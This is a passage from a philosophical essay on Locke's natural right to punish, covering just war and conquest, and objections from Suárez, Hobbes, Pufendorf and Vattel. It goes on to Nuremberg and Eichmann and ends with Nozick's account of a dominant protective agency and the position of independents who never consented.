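Without a common judge, a war lasts until the aggressor offers peace, with reparation for the harm done and security for the future. Until then, Locke says in section 20, the innocent party may destroy the aggressor "whenever he can", so the aggressor cannot end the war just by running away or ceasing to fight. The war can also end after the aggressor is captured, if his captor agrees to spare his life in exchange for limited obedience (sections 24 and 172).

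The terms of peace match the two purposes for which Locke allows anyone to harm another. Once Abe has paid for the goat and made Bea safe, she has no further reason to use force against him, except perhaps as a warning to others. Locke leaves open whether Cal may still punish Abe as a warning. Cal probably may, since Bea cannot waive his right to punish. But if Abe expects Cal to flog him regardless, he has less reason to offer Bea peace.

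Security is also much harder to provide than reparation. Abe can give Bea a dozen chickens, but he cannot prove that he will leave her alone next year, and no court will hold him to his promise. If Bea is nervous enough, she could reject every offer he makes and stay at war with him for life. Locke needs a standard for how much security she can reasonably demand, but he does not supply one.

### What a just victor may take

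Much of chapter 16, on conquest, is about what the winner of a just war does not gain. He gets no power over the allies who fought beside him (section 177). Among the enemy, he has power only over those who "actually assisted, concurred, or consented" to the unjust force (section 179). The rest are innocent even if their government started the war, because they had no right to wage an unjust war and so could not have given their rulers one. Children are innocent too, and the victor's power over their fathers ends when the fathers die (section 189).

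The victor has no general title to the losers' property either. Locke admits in section 180 that this will seem "a strange doctrine", as he had said of the right to punish, and he explains it by returning to the highway thief. The traveller may kill the thief, but if he takes the thief's money and lets him go, he commits robbery himself (section 182). By using force, the thief forfeited his life and nothing else. Only damage gives anyone a claim on another's goods, so the victor may recover his losses and the costs of the war. But if the loser's estate cannot both pay the victor and feed the loser's children, a victor with enough to spare must give up part of what he is owed (section 183).

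Locke also argues in section 184 that war damages never equal the value of a country's land. An invading army usually destroys a year or two of produce, and seldom as much as four or five. Land keeps yielding forever, so he reckons it is worth more than a hundred times five years' produce. He limits this argument to places where people possess all the land and none lies waste, and he does not think this is true of much of America.

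Above all, the victor does not gain a right to govern. If the old government has fallen, the people who took no part in the war may set up a new one (section 185), and promises he forces from them do not bind them (section 186). If he tries to take their property, he becomes an aggressor at war with them (section 196). So an enforcer who stays on to rule the innocent gives others the right to use force against him.

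### The appeal to heaven

All these rules assume that we know who the aggressor is. Often each side accuses the other, and where no judge on earth can decide between them, Locke says they have only "an appeal to heaven". He means going to war and answering to God for it. His example is Jephthah, who leads the Israelites against the Ammonites in the Book of Judges. The Ammonite king says that Israel took his land. Jephthah sends him a message arguing that it did not and calling on God to judge between the two peoples. The king ignores the message, and Jephthah leads out his army.

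Locke concludes in section 21 that each person must judge in his own conscience whether someone else has put himself in a state of war with him, and will answer for that judgement on the last day. Section 241 repeats the point. Locke's example is Jephthah, who appealed to God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led his army into battle. The Ammonite king could have made the same appeal just as sincerely.

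For Locke, victory does not show that God judged the winner to be right. An unjust conqueror gains no right by winning, and the children of the people he conquered may appeal to heaven again and again until they recover what they lost (section 176). God gives his verdict only after death, so the appeal leaves the dispute unsettled on earth.

Locke attaches some conditions. Whoever appeals to heaven "must be sure he has right on his side", and the right must be worth the trouble and cost (section 176). When a prince and some of his people disagree about a serious matter on which the law is silent or doubtful, Locke thinks the body of the people should be the umpire, and that they may appeal to heaven only if the prince refuses (section 242). He does not say that strangers about to fight must also first offer to accept an umpire, if a suitable one is available, though that would be a natural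 extension. He chooses the people as umpire because they gave the prince his power, and no one stood in that position towards Israel and Ammon.

The prospect of divine judgement may well restrain someone who fears he is mistaken, but it does much less to restrain someone who is certain God agrees with him, and nothing to restrain someone who does not believe in it.

### Proportion against deterrence

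The proportion Locke requires in section 8 and the deterrence he requires in section 12 can lead to different penalties when some offences are easier to hide than others, though he writes as if they always led to the same one. Suppose the islanders catch a goat-thief with probability *p*, and he must then return the goat and suffer a further penalty that he minds as much as losing *F* goats. On average each theft gains him (1 − *p*) − *pF* goats, so theft is an ill bargain only if *F* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. The further penalty must therefore be worse than losing one goat if they catch half the thieves, and worse than losing nineteen if they catch one in twenty.

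By contrast, the islanders are sure to catch a man who breaks his neighbour's arm in front of witnesses, so a fairly mild penalty may be enough to deter people like him. Deterrence then requires a harsher punishment for stealing one goat at night than for breaking an arm, although most people would think breaking the arm was worse.

Locke could deny that proportion and deterrence conflict, because section 8 of the *Second Treatise of Government* describes the proportionate penalty as "so much as may serve for reparation and restraint". But if any penalty that deters is proportionate, proportion no longer limits deterrence. Alternatively, proportion could set a ceiling on punishment, which fits section 87, where each person may punish as he thinks the offence deserves, and with death only if he thinks the crime dreadful enough. A penalty of nineteen goats might then be too severe, and the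 islanders would have to accept that some thefts will be profitable. The ceiling also fits better with Locke's ban on arbitrary power, but he never says how to work out what an offence deserves.

### Forfeited lives and wild beasts

A more serious difficulty is that the limits on punishment do not clearly apply to war. Suppose Abe knocks Bea down, takes the goat and runs. Under section 12 she may punish him only enough to deter such robberies, perhaps by tying him to a tree for a few days. But he has also used force without right and has not offered peace, so under section 20 she may kill him whenever she can. A court would take over once the attack had ended, but the island has none, so Bea can choose which section to apply.

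Locke's treatment of prisoners has the same problem. In section 8 he denies that anyone has absolute power over a criminal "when he has got him in his hands", but in sections 172 and 180 he gives the victor in a just war this power over captured aggressors. Simmons blames "rhetorical zeal" for several passages in which Locke treats any unjust force as an act of war, and takes the graded penalties of section 12 to be Locke's considered view. Simmons's reading is probably a better theory, but it is harder to accept as an interpretation of the chapter on conquest. There Locke reasons carefully that aggressors forfeit their lives but not their goods or their children's freedom, and he uses this to limit what the victor may do.

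Locke's comparisons with animals make excessive punishment more likely. He likens murderers to lions and tigers in section 11, and aggressors in general to beasts in sections 16 and 172. Nobody owes a tiger a proportionate penalty or a chance to make peace, so a punisher who takes the comparison literally can ignore most of the other limits.

Locke can hardly have meant the comparison with tigers literally, since a tiger cannot offer terms of peace as a human aggressor can. The teaching notes *Waldron on Locke* (2014) record Jeremy Waldron's point that much of what Locke says about the treatment of criminals makes sense only if they keep some of their rights. The rule against taking an aggressor's goods seems to be an example, though Olsthoorn warns that it is not decisive, because Locke may be protecting the claims of the aggressor's wife and children rather than the aggressor's own. The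 printed text of section 172 calls the aggressor a "noxious brute" with whom mankind can have neither society nor security. In a copy he corrected, Locke describes the brute as one "that is destructive to their being", which at least ties the comparison to a deadly threat.

### Judging one's own restraint

Even if Locke had removed these conflicts, the person applying the limits in the state of nature would be the person they are supposed to restrain. Bea decides whether Abe's design is settled, whether his offer of peace makes her safe, how much punishment will deter him, and whether she is calm enough to judge, and she may have to do so just after he has robbed her. Locke concedes in section 125 that passion and revenge carry people too far in their own cases, and that people tend to be negligent in the cases of others, so Bea cannot count on Cal to correct her.

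Being answerable to mankind does not solve this problem, because anyone who punishes Bea for going too far must also rely on his own judgement. Such accountability also works only against people whom others are strong enough to punish. Locke complains in section 176 that great robbers are "too big for the weak hands of justice in this world", and anyone powerful enough to defeat a great robber may also be too powerful to punish.

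Outsiders can check some of the limits more easily than others. The other islanders can see whether Bea has moved into Abe's house, put his children to work or started giving orders to everyone else, but not whether she judged calmly or really believed that he would attack her again. Most of the limits on conquest concern conduct that outsiders can see, and an enforcer who breaks them will find it hard to plead an honest mistake.

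## The view that only a superior may punish

Locke's limits assume that Cal has a right to punish. The older and more usual view was that he has none, because punishing is something a superior does to people under his authority. A footballer who is fouled may complain or avoid the next tackle, but only the referee can send the other player off, however bad the foul was. On this view, Abe and Cal are like two players without a referee. Each may defend himself, and they may end up at war, but neither can punish the other.

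The view rests on more than the meaning of "punish". Whoever punishes Abe decides that he is guilty and how much he must suffer, and expects others to treat the matter as settled. If nobody has to accept Cal's decision, Abe has no more reason to submit to it than Cal would have to submit to one of Abe's. Defence needs no such decision, because the attack itself justifies it until the attack ends.

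### Equals and communities

The Spanish theologians of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries developed this view most fully. *Las razones contra el derecho de los particulares a castigar* (Schwember and Loewe, 2023) sets their arguments against Locke's. Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) held that an equal cannot oblige an equal, since neither has more reason to obey than the other. He added that if they fought over it, the war would be just on both sides.

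Locke can partly answer Suárez's objection. Cal is enforcing a law that already bound Abe, not giving him orders, and if Abe is guilty, only Cal has justice on his side. But that law does not fix the penalty, so when Cal chooses flogging, he does claim to decide for an equal. The objection is therefore stronger against Cal's choice of punishment than against his belief that Abe deserves to be punished.

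Suárez still had to explain how a state can punish if none of its members could. He answered that God gives political power directly to the whole community as soon as people form one, and that they cannot prevent this. Locke's principle that nobody can give more power than he has does not count against this account, because the individuals give nothing. Readers who do not accept the appeal to God will want another explanation. The example of a parliament, which can repeal a law that no single member could, does not provide one, because a constitution gives parliament that power and Suárez needs a power that exists before anyone has written a constitution.

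For these theologians, people had to belong to a community before anyone could punish them. Wachspress (2018), in *The Criminal and the Enemy in Seventeenth Century English Thought*, finds the same structure in their theory of war. Commonwealths were themselves members of a wider human community, and a prince who fought a just war acted temporarily as that community's authority when he punished the wrongdoer. This concession is awkward for their view. If a prince may judge his equals because nobody stands above them, Bea can ask why the same reason doesn't allow her to judge Abe.

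Luis de Molina argued against a private right to punish in 1593. If people could avenge wrongs wherever they had no superior, he said, they could also do so when a court neglected its duty or could not prove the crime, and the founders of a state could keep the right for themselves. A Lockean can deny the first point, since people who join a commonwealth give up private judgement generally, not only in the cases its courts get right. A Lockean can accept the second point and say that the founders would be unwise to keep the right.

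Molina also made an exception for places with no state. There, he let a family or village punish wrongdoers from another village, even though it was not their superior, but he still forbade any individual to do so. He called this stateless condition barbarous because anyone can easily become blind when judging his own case. The exception suggests that he worried about biased judges at least as much as about punishers who lacked superior rank.

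Schwember and Loewe raise a related problem. A just punishment needs a fair procedure, but natural law gives only general principles, such as hearing both sides, and does not set time limits or rules for presenting evidence. If Bea and Abe each favour a different reasonable procedure, they need another procedure to choose between the two, then another to choose that one, and so on. Schwember and Loewe think this may well show that private people have no right to punish.

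That conclusion does not yet follow, because Bea and Abe may also disagree about who is attacking whom, with no agreed procedure for settling it, and nearly everyone still accepts a right of self-defence. Unlike self-defence, punishment can usually wait for a procedure, so the difficulty gives the islanders a strong reason to agree on one before they punish anyone. It is weaker evidence that they would have no right to punish if agreement proved impossible.

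### The right that Hobbes's subjects left behind

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) defines punishment as harm that a public authority inflicts on someone it has judged to have broken the law, in order to make people readier to obey. Private revenge therefore cannot be punishment. Even a sovereign's officers commit an act of hostility, rather than punish, if they hurt someone without a public hearing, exceed the penalty stated in the law, or act against him for something that was legal when he did it. Harm smaller than the benefit gained from the crime does not count as punishment either.

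Hobbes traces the sovereign's right to punish to the right everyone had before there was a commonwealth, which was to do whatever he thought necessary to preserve himself, including killing. The subjects laid that right down and the sovereign kept his, so it was "not given, but left to him". Hobbes denies that the subjects gave the sovereign a right to hurt them, because no one can bind himself not to resist violence. They do promise to help the sovereign punish others, but that promise does not create the right to punish either.

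Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes, points out that this right is a poor basis for the sovereign's right to punish. It is a right to save one's own life, and most crimes do not threaten the sovereign's life. It also does not make anyone a public authority, since Cal had the same right on the island. Hobbes seems to require more from the subjects when he discusses usurpers. He says a usurper's sentences are not punishments because the condemned man is not their author, which implies that he is the author of a lawful sentence. Perhaps subjects authorise the sovereign's sentences while keeping the right to resist them. This would explain what makes the sentences public, but it would also mean that the subjects contributed something after all.

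Scholars therefore classify Hobbes differently. Hüning (2000), in *„Nonne puniendi potestas reipublicae propria est“*, treats him as the source of a tradition, running through Pufendorf to Kant, in which only sovereigns punish. Wachspress groups him with Grotius and Locke, because Hobbes ultimately relies on the right of war to justify violence against a subject. The two readings are compatible, because Hobbes reserves the word "punishment" for what the sovereign does, but the sovereign does it by a right that everyone once had.

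Abe gains nothing from this restriction. In Hobbes's state of nature, Cal cannot punish him, but Cal may kill him, guilty or innocent, if he thinks his own safety requires it. A commonwealth may likewise harm an innocent foreigner for its own benefit, so long as it breaks no earlier agreement. Locke allows punishment only of the guilty, and only in proportion to the crime. A theory that denies people the right to punish makes them safer only if it also limits war.

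### Pufendorf on strength and merit

Samuel Pufendorf kept the link between punishment and sovereignty but rejected Hobbes's view that people are naturally at war. His *On the Duty of Man and Citizen (II)* says that in the natural state each person answers only to God and is "subject to the authority of no man". *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* adds that neither strength nor excellence of nature is enough on its own to give someone the power to impose obligations. So Cal does not become Abe's superior just by being stronger or a better man. Grotius, by contrast, had thought that good judgement and innocence of wrongdoing might be enough.

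Pufendorf applied the same reasoning to states. He denied that any positive law of nations binds them "as the ordinance of a superior power". According to Pärtel Piirimäe's chapter in Zurbuchen's *The Law of Nations and Natural Law 1625–1800* (2019), he rejected punishment between states altogether. Pufendorf did allow a sovereign to wage war on people who killed and ate innocent travellers, but only if the victims were that sovereign's subjects.

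A religious Lockean can reply, as Simmons does on Locke's behalf, that Cal acts with the authority of God, who is superior to both men. This is a good reply if Cal can show that God appointed him, but Pufendorf could accept that God rules both men and still doubt that He has appointed either of them to enforce His law.

### Vattel and the enemies of mankind

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel (1714–1767) thought that equals can punish each other, but only for injuries they have suffered themselves. The second book of his *Law of Nations* (1758) derives a nation's right to punish solely from its right to provide for its own safety. Vattel was surprised that Grotius had given every sovereign an "odd kind of right" to punish grave offences against nature that did not affect that sovereign.

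Vattel feared how people would use such a right. He said it "opens a door to all the ravages of enthusiasm and fanaticism", and he condemned the Europeans who had conquered American peoples on the pretext of civilizing them. He thought nations ought to help one another improve, but that forcing help on someone requires authority over him, which no nation has over another. In the terms used for Locke, Vattel accepts the victim's special right to punish but rejects the general right.

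Vattel was not consistent about this. Piirimäe collects passages in which he lets all nations join together to punish "the common enemies of the human race", including peoples who live by plundering their neighbours and nations that make war for pleasure. He goes further with monstrous tyrants, whom any brave man may kill. Vattel could defend the first two exceptions by saying that such nations threaten everyone, so each state that joins in is protecting itself. But that is Locke's argument from danger, and it restores the general right to punish the worst offenders.

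The exception for warlike nations is narrow. A state that offers any pretext for its war, even a baseless one, does not count as a monster, because it thereby admits that it owes others a justification. In practice Vattel was more willing to call for joint action. Elisabetta Fiocchi Malaspina, in a chapter of Bergsmo and Buis's *Philosophical Foundations of International Criminal Law* (2018), recounts that in 1757 Vattel protested to the government of Berne against Prussia's invasion of Saxony, whose ruler made him an adviser in 1759. After the protest, he told a Saxon minister that his book showed why all powers must unite to chastise a state that introduced such harmful practices, though Prussia was hardly a nation that fought for the love of fighting.

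### Harel on private condemnation

The legal philosopher Alon Harel defends a modern version of the view that only a public body can punish. He argues that punishment expresses condemnation, which must come from the public whose law the offender broke. On his view, a private jailer can inflict the same suffering as a state jailer but expresses only a private judgement, so he does not punish. Jason Brennan, who criticises this argument in *Consequences Matter More*, takes Harel to hold that it is metaphysically impossible for anyone but a government's agents to punish.

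Brennan thinks private agents can do everything that Harel reserves for public ones. He also argues that it would not matter much if only state employees could punish, because there might be better reasons to hire private firms to do something very similar, which he calls "schpunishment". He is writing about prisons, but Cal could say the same on the island. If a flogging restrains Abe and deters others, it serves Locke's purposes whether or not it counts as punishment.

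Brennan's reply defeats the argument as a claim about what punishment is. It does not answer Abe, who might complain that he is at the mercy of Cal's opinion. If equals wrong one another by enforcing their private judgements, schpunishment is wrong too, however well it works. But that premise is a moral claim, which Kant tried to prove, and analysing the concept of punishment cannot establish it.

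### What defence and reparation leave out

Without a right to punish, the islanders may still defend themselves and one another, and they may still collect reparation. Bea may fight Abe off, and Cal may help her. During the Spanish conquest of America, theologians debated whether a ruler may go to war to save innocent people or to punish those who harm them. Schwember and Loewe note that a follower of Suárez can accept war for rescue and reject war for punishment. Molina let people take what they were owed, on their own authority, when they had no other way to get it, so Bea may still take her dozen chickens.

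People who may not punish can still achieve much of the restraint that Locke wanted from punishment by defending themselves. If Abe has raided Bea three nights running and swears to come back, she and Cal may hold him for as long as he remains a threat. They lose more of the deterrence, because having to return a stolen goat is seldom enough to put a thief off. The islanders may also charge a thief what it cost to find him, but no more than that, even if a higher charge would deter theft.

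Murder is the hardest case. If Abe kills Bea out of an old grudge and does not intend to harm anyone else, Cal may not harm him for it once the killing is over. Cal may collect compensation for Bea's children if they ask him to, and he may refuse to trade with Abe or speak to him, since Abe has no claim to his company. Many people will think this is far too little, and will be tempted to say that Abe is still dangerous so that they can call his punishment defence. This would be worse in one respect, because punishment requires a past offence, which other people can investigate, while defence against a lasting danger may rest on little more than a forecast.

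### Nuremberg and Jerusalem

Lockeans can reply that courts have punished people who shared no superior with their judges. Simmons's example was Nuremberg, where American, British, French and Soviet judges tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, sentenced twelve to death and acquitted three. The defendants were not subject to the four powers when they committed their crimes.

Hobbes would have denied that the Nuremberg sentences were punishment. He classed harm to a declared enemy as hostility, along with harm for an act that no law forbade when it was done. The defendants said that waging aggressive war was such an act. But Hobbes also thought every kind of harm lawful in declared hostility, so on his account the Allies could lawfully have shot all the defendants, including the three they acquitted. For a time the British government did favour executing Nazi leaders without trial. Hobbes's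 account of hostility cannot explain any moral difference the trial may have made.

A better answer is that the Allies had become the superior by the time of the trial. Germany had surrendered unconditionally, and in June 1945 the four powers took supreme authority over it. The tribunal appealed to the legislative power of the countries to which Germany had surrendered. Murder was also already a crime in Germany, so the judges did not have to invent an offence for many of the charges. A Lockean will say that the surrender only brought the criminals within reach and that the right to punish them came from what they had done, and Nuremberg is consistent with either explanation.

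The trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, is a harder case for the older view. Israeli agents seized him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the next year and sentenced him to death. Nobody had surrendered to Israel, which did not exist when he committed his crimes. Anyone who thinks the court punished him justly must give up the claim that only someone who was the offender's superior at the time of the offence may punish him.

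Someone can approve of Eichmann's trial without accepting that anyone may punish. Locke's rule would have allowed the agents to kill Eichmann in Buenos Aires, along with any passer-by who knew what he had done. One could instead hold that punishment requires a public body with a fair procedure, whether or not the offender ever belonged to it. Molina's exception for villages was already close to this. The revised view still rules out Cal acting alone, but it allows much of what Locke wanted among states, since any state with decent courts could punish grave wrongs committed anywhere.

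## Why Lockeans hand the right to a government

A Lockean can agree that courts should do the punishing and still hold that Cal had the right to punish before there were any courts. Locke held this view himself. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he grants that people judge badly in their own cases, since a man who unjustly injures his brother is unlikely to condemn himself for it. He says civil government is the proper remedy, provided that it is better than the state of nature.

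On this account, people give up the right by agreement, because doing so is sensible. Nobody in Locke's state of nature does wrong merely by keeping it. Later Lockeans have disagreed about what a government may do to people who never agreed to give up the right, and about whether a government can become the only punisher in some way other than by agreement.

### Law, judges and power

Locke says in sections 124 to 126 that the state of nature lacks a settled and known law, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and enough power to carry out a just sentence.

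Locke blames the lack of a settled law mostly on the people subject to it. He thinks the law of nature is plain to any rational person, but that people who have not studied it, or who stand to lose by it, will not admit that it applies to them. In section 136 he adds that this law is unwritten and exists only in people's minds, so it is hard to convince someone who misquotes it that they are wrong.

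There is a better reason for wanting a settled law, which does not depend on anyone's bias. Mack, in *Inconveniences of the State of Nature and Their Remedy*, imagines that Bea starts to irrigate her land and draws so much water from the stream that Abe's mill below her stops. Even if both were honest and well read in Locke, they could disagree about whether Abe has a right to the flow or Bea has a right to use the water that crosses her land. The law of nature forbids harming others in their possessions, but it does not settle whether the flow is one of Abe's possessions, so a society of scrupulous people would still need someone to make rules about water. Mack explains that Locke expected few disputes while people owned little and everyone could see what they had taken. Money brings larger holdings, more kinds of property and greater rewards for fraud.

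A private person can serve as an impartial judge. Bea and Abe could ask Cal to decide about the stream and promise to accept his answer. That works if they both trust Cal and the loser keeps his word. But Abe is less likely to agree to a judge if he has just stolen a goat, and he may fight if Cal comes to punish him. Locke warns that such resistance makes punishment dangerous, and often fatal, to those who attempt it. A government can force Abe to appear and has enough people to make resistance pointless.

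### What members give up

According to sections 128 to 130, everyone in the state of nature has the power to do whatever they think necessary to preserve themselves and others, and the power to punish. People who join a society let its laws regulate the first power and give up the second completely. If Bea has joined a commonwealth, she may still fight Abe off when no constable is nearby, but she may not flog him the next morning. She must also help carry out the commonwealth's sentences when it calls on her. Locke says these sentences are her own, because she or her representative made them, though that may not satisfy her if she voted the other way.

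Mack divides the transfer into two stages. People first hand their rights of enforcement to a political society, and this society then sets up a legislature and an executive. Each member has to consent to the first stage, but after that the majority decides. Locke argues that a political society, as a single body, can move only one way and must go where the greater force carries it. He also says that illness, business and differences of opinion would make unanimity almost impossible, and that a society that required it would not last a day.

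These are good reasons for members to accept majority rule, but they do not apply to anyone who has not joined. In section 95 Locke says that any number of people may form a government because this does no injury to the rest, who are left in the liberty of the state of nature. If forming a government took away the outsiders' right to punish, it would injure them.

In section 105, Locke guesses that many governments began with fathers rather than with a meeting. A father had the same power to punish as anyone else, but his grown children were used to obeying him, so they let him punish them and helped him punish one another. They more or less made him their ruler without deciding to. Locke counts their acceptance of his rule as consent, though it looks more like habit.

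### Rulers who judge their own cause

Locke thinks people give up their power to enforce natural law on the condition that they get a known law and impartial judges in return, since no rational person would agree to be worse off than before. An absolute monarch may provide judges for quarrels between his subjects, but when he injures a subject himself, the subject has nobody to appeal to. Locke concludes that the monarch and his subjects are still in the state of nature.

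People under an arbitrary ruler are worse off than people in the ordinary state of nature, who may at least judge for themselves and defend their rights. In section 137 Locke compares a person exposed to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate men with one exposed to a single man who commands 100,000. The second person is in much more danger, because the commander's will is no better than anyone else's and he has 100,000 times the force. In section 93 Locke says that people who accepted such a ruler would be taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be devoured by lions.

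Every government fails this test to some extent. A citizen who sues the state does so in the state's own courts, before judges it pays. Locke's safeguard is to separate those who make the laws from those who carry them out, so that legislators must live under their own laws. Mack replies that Locke vastly underestimated the ability of legislators to write laws that look general but favour themselves or their friends, and to collude with the executive in enforcing them. He also notes that Locke's well-ordered commonwealth has no separate judicial branch. A government can therefore make bias in one's own cause less common, but it gives the remaining bias much greater force, so whether the exchange is worth making depends on the government.

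Governments remain in the state of nature with one another. Locke leaves foreign policy largely to the prudence of rulers, since laws made in advance cannot direct it well. Bea's government now judges her quarrel with a foreigner for her, but it may be just as partial as she would be.

### How a state could grow without a contract

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tried to show how a state could arise from Locke's state of nature, without assuming that anyone had agreed to set one up. He was answering the individualist anarchist, who asks what right Cal violates when he punishes a guilty man. If Cal violates none, a state that punishes him for this violates his rights.

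Nozick made the question harder by accepting most of the anarchist's premises. Varden stresses in *Nozick's Kantian Roots* that, for Nozick, a state's rights are "decomposable without residue" into the rights of individuals. So he could not answer, as Suárez had, that a community receives a power to punish that none of its members held.

His story begins with neighbours who promise to come when any of them calls for help. This soon becomes tiresome, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome or paranoid member can summon all the others whenever he likes. The group also can't just stay out of quarrels between its members. If it did, it would break up, and aggressors would join as many groups as possible to be safe from punishment. So the groups adopt procedures for finding out who is in the right. They also start to pay some people to do the work, and before long businesses are selling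 protection.

Sooner or later one agency wants to punish a man whom another has promised to protect. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering. One agency may win all the fights, and the loser's customers leave it. Each agency may win near its own headquarters, so people move or change agencies until each has a territory. Or the two may be evenly matched and, to avoid endless fighting, agree to accept the decisions of a court of appeal. In all three cases nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.

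Most markets do not end like this. The second-best loaf in the village feeds Bea just as well however good the best one is, but the second-best protection is of little use to her when the best agency's men are at the door. As customers leave the weaker agencies, those who remain are in more danger, so they leave too. Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation, because people pursuing other aims produce a pattern that looks designed. He compares it with money, and he thinks Locke was wrong to believe that money needed an agreement.

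The story assumes that the agencies try to respect the law of nature. Nozick recognises that an agency might plunder people instead. He hopes that others would unite against it or boycott its customers, but admits that a boycott would work only on very optimistic assumptions. He adds that an open plunderer would have a harder time than a bad state, since nobody would feel a duty to obey it.

Even if the winning agency doesn't plunder anyone, it is not yet a state, because it protects only the people who pay and has not shown that it may stop everyone else from punishing. The anarchist's objection concerns the people who refuse to join, whom Nozick calls independents.

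### The independent at the door

Suppose that Bea and nearly all her neighbours belong to the agency, and Cal does not. Cal decides that Bea has stolen his boat and comes to flog her. The agency's customers could forbid him to enter their land, but Nozick points out that non-members' land would leave gaps in the agency's territory, and that some non-members might use helicopters to avoid crossing customers' land. The agency could let Cal go ahead, investigate afterwards, and punish him if he was wrong. But if his punishment is severe enough, it may kill Bea before the agency has investigated. The agency would rather stop him until it knows whether she took the boat.

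Cal can object that Bea is guilty, so he has a right to punish her, and that it is not his fault if the agency doesn't know she is guilty. His objection would succeed if the right to punish depended only on guilt, but Nozick replies that it also depends on knowledge. If an act would wrong someone unless a certain fact is true, a person may not do the act until he has taken proper care to find out whether the fact is true. Bea may resist anyone who tries to punish her by a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or whose reliability she has had no chance to judge. She may also appoint the agency to resist for her. The agency can publish a list of the procedures it accepts and announce that it will punish anyone who uses a different one on its customers.

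This seems right as far as it goes. A man who picks a name out of a hat and happens to flog the thief shows contempt for her rights, even though she is guilty. The point also adds to Locke, who tells punishers to be calm and proportionate but says almost nothing about evidence.

Nozick argues against letting Cal use his bad procedure and making him pay for his mistakes, because people would live in fear. He imagines someone who learns that his arm may be broken and that, if it is, he will receive $500 more than full compensation. On balance he should welcome this, but he will still be afraid. If private punishers could flog people in error and pay them afterwards, even those who were never flogged would live with this fear. Nobody would be responsible for all of it, because each punisher might add too little risk to frighten anyone by himself.

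But every procedure sometimes convicts the innocent, including the agency's own. So the agency needs to know how much risk is too much, and Nozick concedes that this is hard to settle within a theory of natural rights. One might say that an act violates a person's rights if its expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size, reaches a certain level. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. But if the level is as low as a penny, hardly anything is allowed. Even if a death counts as a loss of only £1,000,000, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has an expected harm of £1, a hundred times the limit, so people could not drive to the shops. If the level is higher, somebody has to choose it, and in the state of nature no institution is entitled to choose for everyone.

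Nozick considers forbidding a risky act, allowing it if the person who does it compensates those he actually harms, and allowing it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since each gains the freedom to do the same. None of these gives him a precise line between acts that may be forbidden and acts that may not. He argues that people may forbid an act that is too risky, but must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage in ordinary life. For example, they may stop an epileptic from driving, but they must help with his travel costs, since they gain safety and he loses the use of a car.

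The agency owes Cal compensation on the same principle, because forbidding him to use his own procedure against its customers makes it harder for him to defend his rights against them. The cheapest way to compensate him is to protect him in his disputes with them, while he contributes what it would have cost him to enforce his rights himself. The result is Nozick's minimal state, in which everyone in the territory has protection and some people pay more so that others can have it. Nozick argues that the extra payments are compensation for a restriction, so they do not commit him to redistributing money for other purposes.

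Cal may not feel compensated. The service makes up for his reduced ability to defend himself, but if he wanted to be his own judge, having the agency judge for him does not replace that. And unless he and the agency agree on an arbitrator, the agency decides how unreliable his procedure is and how much it owes him for forbidding it. It is then judging its own case, which was Locke's main complaint against the state of nature.

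### A monopoly in fact

On Nozick's account, the agency has only a de facto monopoly. It claims no right that Cal lacks, but only the agency is strong enough to act on its own opinion every time. Everyone has the right to stop unreliable punishers, so Cal may stop the agency if its procedures are unreliable.

This answers the anarchist in many cases. If Cal's procedure is reckless, the agency may stop him, and it needs no special status to do so. But suppose Cal spends a month questioning witnesses while the agency's investigators are lazy. Then Cal has the better claim, and the agency's only advantage is that it has more men. It might honestly believe its procedure is better, which would make it less blameworthy, but Cal still wouldn't have to obey it. In the terms used for Locke's island, Nozick has given the agency permission to stop certain people, but a state also claims the authority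 to tell everyone what to do.

He tries to strengthen the agency's position by asking whether people hold the right to punish separately or together. If they hold it separately, the first person to reach a thief may impose the whole penalty, leaving none for others, or may punish him too lightly before stricter punishers arrive. If they hold it together, nobody may punish without the others' authority. The dominant agency then has the best claim to punish, because nearly everybody has authorised it and it overrides fewer people than any rival would.

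The best claim to a right may not be enough to establish it. If ninety-seven of a field's hundred owners agree to sell it, they have a much better claim to sell than the other three have, but they do not yet have a right to sell the whole field. Locke could let a majority decide for the rest only because all of them had already agreed to form one body, and the independents have agreed to nothing. Treating the right to punish as jointly held also implies that nobody could have punished anyone before there were agencies, because nobody had the others' authority. Nozick would then be closer to Suárez than to Locke, and would need to explain how the first agency acquired a right to punish for its customers when none of them could exercise that right alone.

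Varden thinks followers of Nozick would do better to distinguish, as Kant did, between what private people may do to one another and what a public authority may do. But they would then have to give up the premise that a state's rights are only the combined rights of individuals, and that premise made the anarchist's challenge worth answering.

### People who never agreed

Simmons accepts that premise and draws the conclusion Nozick hoped to avoid, that no existing state has an exclusive right to punish, because hardly anyone has given up their own right to do so. The state may still punish Abe for theft, but it has no right to stop Cal from punishing him if Cal is willing to do it properly.

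Locke's text supports this conclusion more strongly than he can have wanted. In sections 121 and 122 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that people who live under a government's protection must obey its laws, but that even a lifetime there does not make a foreigner a member of the society. Only an "express promise and compact" does that. Most native-born citizens have promised nothing, so a naturalised citizen who has sworn an oath is more clearly a member of Locke's commonwealth than they are. Locke describes people as giving up the right to punish when they join, so his account suggests that most native-born citizens have not given it up.

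A defender of the state can reply that tacit consent is enough for this purpose. While Cal lives in England, he must obey English law, which forbids him to flog thieves. He still has the right but cannot use it until he leaves. This is probably the best that Locke can do for the state without an oath. But someone who was born in a country and would find it hard to leave has hardly agreed to its laws just by staying.

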